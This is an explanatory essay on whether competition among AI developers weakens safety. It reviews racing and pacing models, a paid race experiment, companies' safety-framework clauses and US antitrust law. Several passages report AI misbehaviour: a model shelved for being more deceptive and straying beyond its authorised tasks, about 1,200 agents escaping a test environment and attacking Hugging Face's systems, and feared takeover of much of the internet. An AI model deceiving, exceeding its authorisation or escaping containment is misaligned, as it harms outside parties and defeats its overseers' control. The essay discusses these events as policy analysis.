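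The results are also sensitive to how much a head start matters. If it mattered half as much, the companies would spend 8% of their compute on research and take 29 months, with a risk of 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81%.

Gan's assumptions conflict if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because the companies would then spend more than half their compute on research even without a contest. That limit is awkward because surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5–10%. Gan replies that a full-speed takeoff should be riskier than these general estimates, which also cover slower paths.

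The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so a company can reduce its exposure by moving through it faster. If Gan keeps the effect of a head start from the main scenario, the companies race at the 95% limit, and removing the contest first still closes more than 90% of the gap. A short takeoff therefore casts more doubt on the assumption of 50% research than on the importance of the contest.

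Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. It helps only if people learn more about safety in the extra time. When Gan assumes that safety knowledge does not grow with time, waiting only adds months of exposure to the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the companies.

### More competitors

In Gan's main scenario, adding competitors makes each company race harder. Two companies spend 11% of their compute on research and face a 53% risk of catastrophe. With three companies, the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%. Each company has more rivals to take the prize from and considers a smaller share of the danger.

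These figures apply when the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own danger instead, the others may slow down when it joins, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five companies.

Each new company in Gan's model also brings its own compute. In reality, entrants compete for scarce chips and staff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to this by dividing a fixed pool of resources among companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. A company can't use the same resources for both speed and safety. In this model, when more companies share the pool, each devotes a larger part of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

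When enough companies are competing, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This would help explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. They may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down, because then they wouldn't have to keep up.

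Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same threshold. With few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer because each company can put more into safety as well as speed, while with many companies they make it more dangerous. Restricting compute could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few competitors. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of companies and then supporting those that remain, although she acknowledges that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation.

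Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one company. They expect that if one company convincingly commits to restraint, its rivals will slow down, which can leave them all better off. In Gan's model, when one company takes a small step back, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with their existing businesses, and otherwise they speed up.

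Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. If a catastrophe harms both competitors equally, whoever causes it, the harm cancels out when either competitor compares racing with waiting. Making the catastrophe worse therefore deters neither of them and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which competitors deploy AI despite an expected loss.

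The loss from a catastrophe cancels out only if waiting doesn't change the chance of one. In Gan's model, waiting does change it, because each company's own speed adds to the danger. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which a severe enough catastrophe turns the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. They consider competitors who haven't started racing, while Tan's competitors each assume the other will continue. Tan's assumption seems more realistic for one American developer with several close rivals, since its pause might only change who takes the risk. It is less convincing for American developers as a group, because the next competitor would be months behind.

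### Liability, reputation and paying customers

In most of these models, the only benefit a developer gets from being careful is a lower risk of catastrophe. Real developers may also lose customers or be ordered by a court to pay damages if they are careless. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies therefore spend money to make the chatbot safer and will pay the supplier more for a safer model.

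Competition can increase safety here. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But very strong competition can reduce total spending, because it leaves the agencies less profit to invest. The supplier may still spend too little on safety. Its improvements help every agency, and the agencies together would be willing to pay for more of them, but each negotiates its own fee.

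Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. Customers have less influence when the people harmed aren't customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated sexual images made without the subject's consent, which cause the victim harm that the developer doesn't suffer. It also warns that companies that delay a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals.

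Reputation may not help much with the largest accidents either. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects that an AI equivalent of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the US would damage the whole industry's reputation. A careless developer would then bear only part of the damage it caused, as with the hazard externality. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, argues that the law should require developers to insure against catastrophic risks.

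Liability could in principle make a developer bear the rest of the harm it risks. In Gan's main scenario, a company that had to pay for all the harm it risked doing to its rivals would behave as if it bore the full hazard, which would reduce the risk from 75% to 33%. Tan finds that a large enough liability would eliminate the suicide region. No court could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan thinks liability would still deter reckless deployment, because a developer can't know beforehand whether a failure would be total or merely very expensive. This deterrent is weaker for a company that couldn't pay for a very expensive failure, since it can't lose more than it owns.

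## Does being ahead make a developer more careful?

All three companies in Gan's model start from the same position, so the model can't show whether a company in front behaves differently from one behind. A leader can lose some of its lead and still finish first, so perhaps it can be more careful. But it also has more to lose if the follower doesn't slow down too. Formal models support both arguments, and which one holds depends mostly on what the leader gives up by waiting.

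### When a leader waits for its follower

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A company's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold, the highest capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady speed g. Since g is less than 1, a company that stays at full speed eventually passes the threshold.

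A disaster can't happen while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and advancing further never makes one less likely. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Only the leader's capability affects the risk, so a follower can advance at full speed without adding risk until it catches up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits of e^(αA − βB) until a disaster occurs. Its profits grow with its own capability, at a rate set by α, and shrink as its rival improves, at a rate set by β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both companies earn more if they advance by the same amount. They summarize the danger of racing as the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as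 it is under the actual, changing risk.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2. If both companies race instead of keeping level with the threshold, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, this extra growth outweighs the danger for them, so both race and no lasting restraint is possible.

The other cutoff applies to a company whose rival will race no matter what the company does. If the company slows to the speed of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which equals 1. When the effective hazard is above 1, even this company gains by slowing down for a while, so permanent racing by both companies is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

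Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a trust dilemma.

These rates are per unit of time, and the unit is arbitrary, so suppose that profits double every year when both companies race. With β half of α and g still 1/2, the cutoffs correspond to a 29% and a 50% chance of disaster per year. Companies that grow this fast would keep racing despite dangers that almost anyone else would find intolerable. The model probably exaggerates their willingness to race, because profits in it can grow forever. It also counts only the companies' lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

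In the pacing equilibrium, a leader at the threshold increases its capability only as fast as safety improves, while the follower catches up at full speed. Once they are level, both keep to the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader that starts 0.1 units of capability ahead, which makes its profits about 35% higher than the follower's. The table shows what the leader's future profits are worth to it, as a multiple of its starting rate of profit. The last two figures are theirs, and the first follows from the same formulas.

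| What the companies do | Value to the leader |
| --- | --- |
| Leader waits at the threshold, then both pace | 0.3699 |
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 |
| Leader waits at the threshold, then both race | 0.3396 |

Waiting therefore benefits the leader only if the follower will also hold back once it catches up, so the leader can't bring about the better outcome just by slowing down. If the follower keeps racing, the leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

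The leader's willingness to wait also depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the danger is the same at any distance above the threshold and the other numbers are unchanged. At a hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that the leader waits only if its profits are less than about 2.4 times the follower's. At a hazard of 0.75, the limit is about 1.5 times. In this range, a company that is far ahead is less willing to wait than one that is slightly ahead, because a longer lead means a longer wait and a bigger advantage to give up. Above a hazard of 1, the leader waits regardless of the size of its lead.

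This assumes that safety has kept up. If the threshold is far below the leader's capability, the leader keeps racing, because a long pause would mean giving up growth while its existing systems remained dangerous for some time. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier because it shortens any pause and reduces how much growth a company gives up by pacing. If g is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

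### Progress that rivals can't see

In Gan's model, a joint promise to hold back would not last. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can keep such a promise more easily because each sees at once when the other speeds up and can respond by racing. As long as both prefer pacing to racing and the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat of a permanent race keeps them both at the threshold.

But developers use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model as a fixed lag before a rival can see a new capability. A company can then race in secret and have a lead by the time its rival responds. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the earlier values, their formula allows pacing only if the rival finds out before the secret lead makes the racing company about 2.5 times as profitable as the rival. At a hazard of 0.75, the limit is about 1.5 times.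 Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag because racing is too dangerous even when it goes undetected.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, follow their internal research. In their model, a system is harmless until the company deploys it. If a system can also cause a disaster before then, outsiders have a second reason to want to know about it.

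Faster detection may not always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a company that stops can never start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If detection is slow enough, the companies may race until disaster is certain, because neither can count on the other to respond in time if it stops. If detection is fast, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

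The two economists then suppose that each company suspects the other may be a fanatic that will never stop. If the companies trust each other very little, they always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each company loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still. This problem is probably worse when stopping is permanent, because a company that could restart would risk less by stopping first.

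### A leader that pauses while the follower races

In a model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader has a better reason to be careful when it is far ahead. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses once whether to pause or race. Winning after pausing is completely safe, but a state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. The more capable state is more likely to win but isn't certain to, and racing has the same effect as an extra 0.15 units of capability.

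Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes. In Preemption, both states race, and in Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, the states face a trust dilemma. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

Their formulas give the results below when the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. Each number is how bad a loss of control must be to produce that outcome, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

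| Leader's advantage | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | below 1.59 | never | 1.59 to 8.86 | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | never | 2.79 to 4.31 | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | 1.35 to 3.56 | never | above 3.56 |
| 0.3 | never | below 3.93 | never | above 3.93 |

Subversion appears once the lead is about as large as the boost a follower gets from racing. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both race and 62% if it pauses alone. Pausing alone cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to less than 6%, because only a win by the follower is then dangerous. With a lead of 0.3, the leader would pause however mild a loss of control was, because the extra safety outweighs its slightly lower chance of winning.

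In this model, a longer lead makes the leader more careful but the follower more reckless. When the leader pauses, an evenly matched rival also pauses if the harm from a catastrophe would be more than 1.59 times the value of winning. A rival that trails by 0.3 pauses only if the harm would be more than 3.93 times that value, because it has almost no chance of winning unless it cuts corners.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader becomes less willing to wait as its lead grows, because waiting lets the follower catch up completely and the leader loses its whole lead and the profits that went with it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that waits loses only part of its advantage and still wins most of the time, so it becomes more willing to wait as its lead grows.

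That second assumption is hard to reconcile with the word "pause". A state that stopped work wouldn't build superintelligence first 62% of the time. The formulas describe a leader that keeps working, very carefully and somewhat more slowly, so they are better evidence for careful development by a leader than for a halt. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a game with a single move is a simplification. They expect that, in a longer game, a pause would make sense until the benefit of more safety work fell below the benefit of being first.

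### How much is a lead worth?

A lead protects a careful state only if the more capable side usually wins. When luck matters more, a lead offers less protection, but states also have less reason to cut corners. If Roussel and colleagues' measure of uncertainty doubles, two evenly matched states are certain to pause once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 2.16 times the value of winning, down from 8.86 times.

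*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the highest score always wins, so that a state can be somewhat ahead and still lose. A race is highly decisive if a small advantage makes victory almost certain. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

When two completely hostile states don't know their own capabilities or each other's, the risk of disaster depends on how reliably the better performer wins. If the better performer always wins, the risk is 50%, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If an advantage of 0.1 gives a state a 62% chance of winning, the risk is about 31%, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula. If the same advantage gives it only a 55% chance, both states choose complete safety, because cutting corners would improve their chances of winning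 too little to be worthwhile.

This result affects how much followers should fear a leader in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is likely to be decisive if the new technology is a further version of an existing one, because the competitors know how to turn resources into progress. Resources matter less if the technology needs an unknown breakthrough. A contest to train ever larger models of the same kind would therefore be more dangerous than a search for a new idea.

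The states' knowledge of each other's capabilities can increase or reduce the risk. If they learn that they are far apart, they compete less, because the leader feels secure and the follower has little hope of winning. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety drastically. Averaged over all possible gaps, states that know both capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own, except in highly decisive races.

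A state may also race because it overestimates its rival. During the Second World War, the United States developed the atomic bomb out of fear that Germany would build one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail.

The discussion so far has assumed that the loser of the race poses no risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's safety affects the risk of disaster, and find that the greater this effect, the more dangerous the race becomes. Each state then bears only part of the responsibility for preventing a disaster, so both do less. This is a serious objection to relying on a careful leader, because if a follower's system can also escape control or help someone make a biological weapon, the leader's restraint removes only part of the danger.

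A follower's behaviour may depend on how hostile it is to the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they have learned how to make it safer. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile follower may deploy it early. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the results as showing that a larger gap between leader and follower reduces the risk when hostility is low and increases it when hostility is high.

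### Copying whatever works

Companies may copy successful competitors instead of calculating their own best strategy. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study how behaviour spreads in a population, models this kind of imitation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a race in which developers choose between safe and unsafe work. Unsafe developers go *s* times as fast as safe ones but may suffer a setback that wipes out all their gains. No developer starts with an advantage, so the model is about what makes racing spread, not about leaders in particular.

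In a short race for a large prize, the results depend on how much faster unsafe work is and how likely it is to cause a setback. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, a population of unsafe developers finishes in two-thirds of the time, so it does better than a safe population as long as the risk is below 33%. But unsafe developers win the entire prize when they compete with safe ones, so unsafe work spreads at any risk below 78%. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would do better if all worked safely, but imitation leads them all to work unsafely. Han and colleagues argue that regulation helps only in this middle range, because below it unsafe work is better for the developers, and above it they choose safety without regulation.

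Those recommendations are based only on the developers' gains, although Han and colleagues get the same ranges when one developer's setback also harms the others in the race. A government that cared about the public would want to regulate at lower levels of risk.

They also include developers who start safely and then copy their opponent's previous move. Such reciprocity sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but in a short race it doesn't change the ranges, because an unsafe opponent gains ground in the first round and a developer that only copies it afterwards never catches up.

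In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) examine races in which developers compete only with those they are connected to. The results hardly change when every developer has the same number of connections, but unsafe development becomes much less common, in both short and long races, when a few developers have very many connections and most have few. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that a regulator might be able to shift a whole industry by influencing a well-connected minority.

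Their result is sometimes relevant to arguments that inequality is good for safety, but the developers in the model are unequal in their connections. A well-connected developer is no faster or richer than the others. It takes part in more races, so more competitors see its results and copy it if it does well. OpenAI may have both this kind of influence and a lot of compute, but a company could have either without the other.

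### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people recruited online to take part in a race of this kind. They put participants in pairs and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

Every race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The player who had gone furthest by the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

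A winner could then lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had always chosen Unsafe under the 60% cap had a 60% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race did not face this risk. Everyone received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more.

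The expected payoff from choosing Unsafe depended heavily on the cap. Two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each under the 10% cap, 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses. They expected players to choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They also expected a person's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. But players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe choices.

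The researchers added the 10% cap later, after players didn't behave as the original model had predicted. Players under that cap chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But 69% of them were from South Africa, compared with 23% under the 60% cap and 43% under the 90% cap. The difference in how often players chose Unsafe was not statistically significant in regressions that accounted for nationality, other personal characteristics and partners' influence on each other.

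### What predicted unsafe choices?

Fernández Domingos and Han found nothing in their preregistered tests, so they looked for other patterns. The strongest predictor in their main regressions was the opponent's previous choice. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression.

Even this result is uncertain. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own average level of Unsafe play, the opponent's choice just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The strongest predictor was the player's own previous choice, with people who had just chosen Unsafe less likely to choose it again. Giving each pair its own average may hide some of the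 influence between partners, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The evidence about position is much weaker. The two full regressions differ only in whether they include the player's first-round choice. In the one that includes it, being ahead is associated with fewer Unsafe choices, but the result is barely significant (p = 0.048). The result is not significant in the other full regression (p = 0.113) or in the preregistered one (p = 0.064).

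These figures also apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to the opposite sign, so being ahead goes with more Unsafe choices. The association is also positive in the simpler regressions, which estimate one effect for all situations, but it isn't significant at the 5% level. Leaders may choose Unsafe more because it moves players forward faster, so those in front are often there because they took risks, and they may keep taking them.

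The experiment therefore doesn't fully support the title. "Drives" implies that falling behind causes unsafe choices, but the experiment didn't randomly assign players to be ahead or behind, and Fernández Domingos and Han say that their regressions don't isolate causes. It would be fairer to say that players tended to match their opponents, and that those who fell behind after a round in which both players chose safely may have been somewhat more inclined to take risks.

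Even if position had a clear effect, the rules would make it hard to interpret. Because only winners could suffer a setback, choosing Unsafe carried no risk for a player who was sure to lose. Under the 90% cap, a player could even earn more by losing on purpose. A player who stayed half a step behind an opponent who always chose Unsafe could expect about 17 units, compared with 7 for matching the opponent throughout. A real AI developer that is behind has no such protection, because a catastrophe caused by the leader would harm it too.

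### From paid players to companies and states

The results of the models and the experiment are most consistent on reciprocity. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back only if they expect their rival to do the same, as do states in the Trust outcome of Roussel and colleagues' model. The experiment's participants could not make agreements, but they also seem to have been guided by what their opponent had just done. This supports the view that a competitor's caution depends partly on the caution it can see in its rival.

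The experiment matches the models less closely on danger. In the models, competitors change their behaviour once the risk passes some cutoff. In Han and colleagues' model, that cutoff is 78% when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, as it was in the experiment. Yet people chose Unsafe equally often whether the cap was 60% or 90%. They may not have worked out the odds, or may not have cared enough about a £2 prize to try. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that competitors will stop racing at the cutoff a model predicts.

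The experiment can't show how often a company would cut corners. Its participants competed against a stranger they would never meet again, decided within two minutes, and could hurt only themselves. A developer's managers have months to decide, with advice from lawyers and engineers, and they answer to investors who may punish delay. They can talk to their rivals and often compete with several at once. A government also has to think about elections and war.

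Such experiments can test a mechanism because the researchers set the rewards. This one didn't test whether leading makes people careful, because the players' own choices determined who led. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start and make everyone lose their money if the winner's technology failed.

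## What has competition done to companies' safety decisions?

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each make some allowance in theirs for less careful rivals.

### Clauses about less careful rivals

OpenAI's clause on responding to competitors with weaker safeguards is the most detailed. The company added it to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025; the first version, from December 2023, had no such clause. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the rival has released such a system and judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain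 more protective than the rival.

Because of that last condition, two companies with the same clause can't keep undercutting each other. But a third company without the clause could still lead both to lower their safety standards to just above its own. The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet when a rival has already made the world more dangerous, because every company can then argue that one more risky model adds little danger.

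Anthropic's policy has changed more. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed looser safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 the company extended this exception to ordinary competitors. It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

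In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *Time* magazine, Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader can be careful if it is far enough ahead. The largest American developers are close together in the race, so Anthropic's conditions for a delay may rarely apply.

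Google DeepMind's clause is the vaguest. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It did not specify what a rival would have to do to trigger a change, or how much it could then weaken its own safeguards.

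The clauses are good evidence that companies expect their rivals' behaviour to affect their own safeguards, but they are not evidence that any company has lowered its safeguards because of a rival.

### Haste and weakened commitments

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is the clearest case of competition weakening a commitment, because the company itself gave competition as a reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were rushing ahead. Anthropic also cited the lack of government action and the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities, so competition was probably one of several causes.

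In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with months previously. People familiar with the tests linked the change to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations may be true. Faster tools can shorten a test without making it worse, but a company with no close rivals would have had less reason to use all the time saved to release sooner.

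Anthropic was under competitive pressure when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. A safety question came up days before the release, according to a press profile reposted on Readwise. The company was then hurrying to keep pace with rivals and closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. A delay would have been expensive, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic cut corners or would have decided differently without competitors.

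### Models that companies held back

Companies have also held models back while rivals were close behind. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer the general public Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, at least for a time.

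A limited release slows the spread of a capability much more than it slows the race to build more capable models. The developer can keep using the model internally, including to build the next one. Selected customers still pay for it, and a model judged too dangerous for the public may impress investors. The decision shows that competition doesn't force a company to release every model to the public, but it is weak evidence that a company would stop developing a model because of the danger.

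OpenAI gave up more in its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters reported that the company cancelled the model's planned October release because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

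The circumstances were unusual. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training, slowing its wider development and pausing work on the next Astra model. Another such incident in October could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers, so a company concerned only with its own profits might also have shelved the model. The delay was also short. The case suggests that competition has less influence when a specific, embarrassing failure is likely than when the danger is remote and shared.

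Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top" that works partly through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This effect seems plausible for visible practices that engineers care about and that barely slow a company down. Amodei acknowledges that although a leading company has the most influence of this kind, being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

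### The proposal to pace the frontier

As recently as January 2026, Amodei seemed to accept the race as a fact. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi criticised Amodei's essay from that month for committing to the race on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown because AI had begun speeding up its own development around the summer and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models are far more useful to study, and he argued that even an extra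 year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step at once and has since begun working with such evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

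Only the first step can work if one company takes it alone, so Amodei changed his mind less than it seems. He still opposed a halt, and what he offered to do unilaterally would make Anthropic easier to inspect but might not slow it down.

Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

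The executives supported different things. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Musk replied "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* treats as support for the argument but not for any specific policy. He added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would resemble the Mythos release, but across the whole industry. It would reduce misuse by customers but would not address incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents running inside OpenAI's own tests.

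### Would pacing protect the incumbents?

The main objection is that the leading companies would benefit from a slowdown they helped design. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption from that law were seeking barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver from competition law. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports both reactions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

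There are good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between AI companies to slow development. If every company slows by the same amount, today's leaders keep their places. Meetings about the pace of development would also give companies a chance to discuss release dates, products and prices. Testing requirements that OpenAI can easily afford might be too expensive for a start-up.

The best reply is that a limit on the most advanced developers need not restrict those behind them. Smaller developers could catch up while the leaders held back, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Whether pacing protects incumbents therefore depends on its design. A cap that applies only above a set capability level narrows the leaders' advantage, whereas a licence that every developer needs tends to preserve it.

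In Gan's model, the common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff also greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. The companies could therefore profit from such a rule and still be right that it is needed, so arguing about the executives' motives is little help in judging the rule. But Gan's calculation leaves out the customers, who would wait longer for better models. Someone other than the companies would have to decide whether the extra safety was worth that wait.

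### What competition law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, whatever their justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement on the pace of AI development could count as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Private plaintiffs can sue as well as the government, and winners receive three times their losses.

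Good intentions are not a complete defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is harmful. If AI developers agreed to slow down because competition was making AI dangerous, their defence would be rather similar.

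Existing antitrust exceptions help only in part. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and to work on technical standards. Joint research on testing methods would fit this law fairly easily, but an agreement that each company will do less of its own research is harder to describe as a joint venture.

Current and former officials mostly think no antitrust exemption is necessary. In Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, has invited developers to bring him specific concerns. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the two antitrust agencies said companies could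 usually share technical information about cyber threats.

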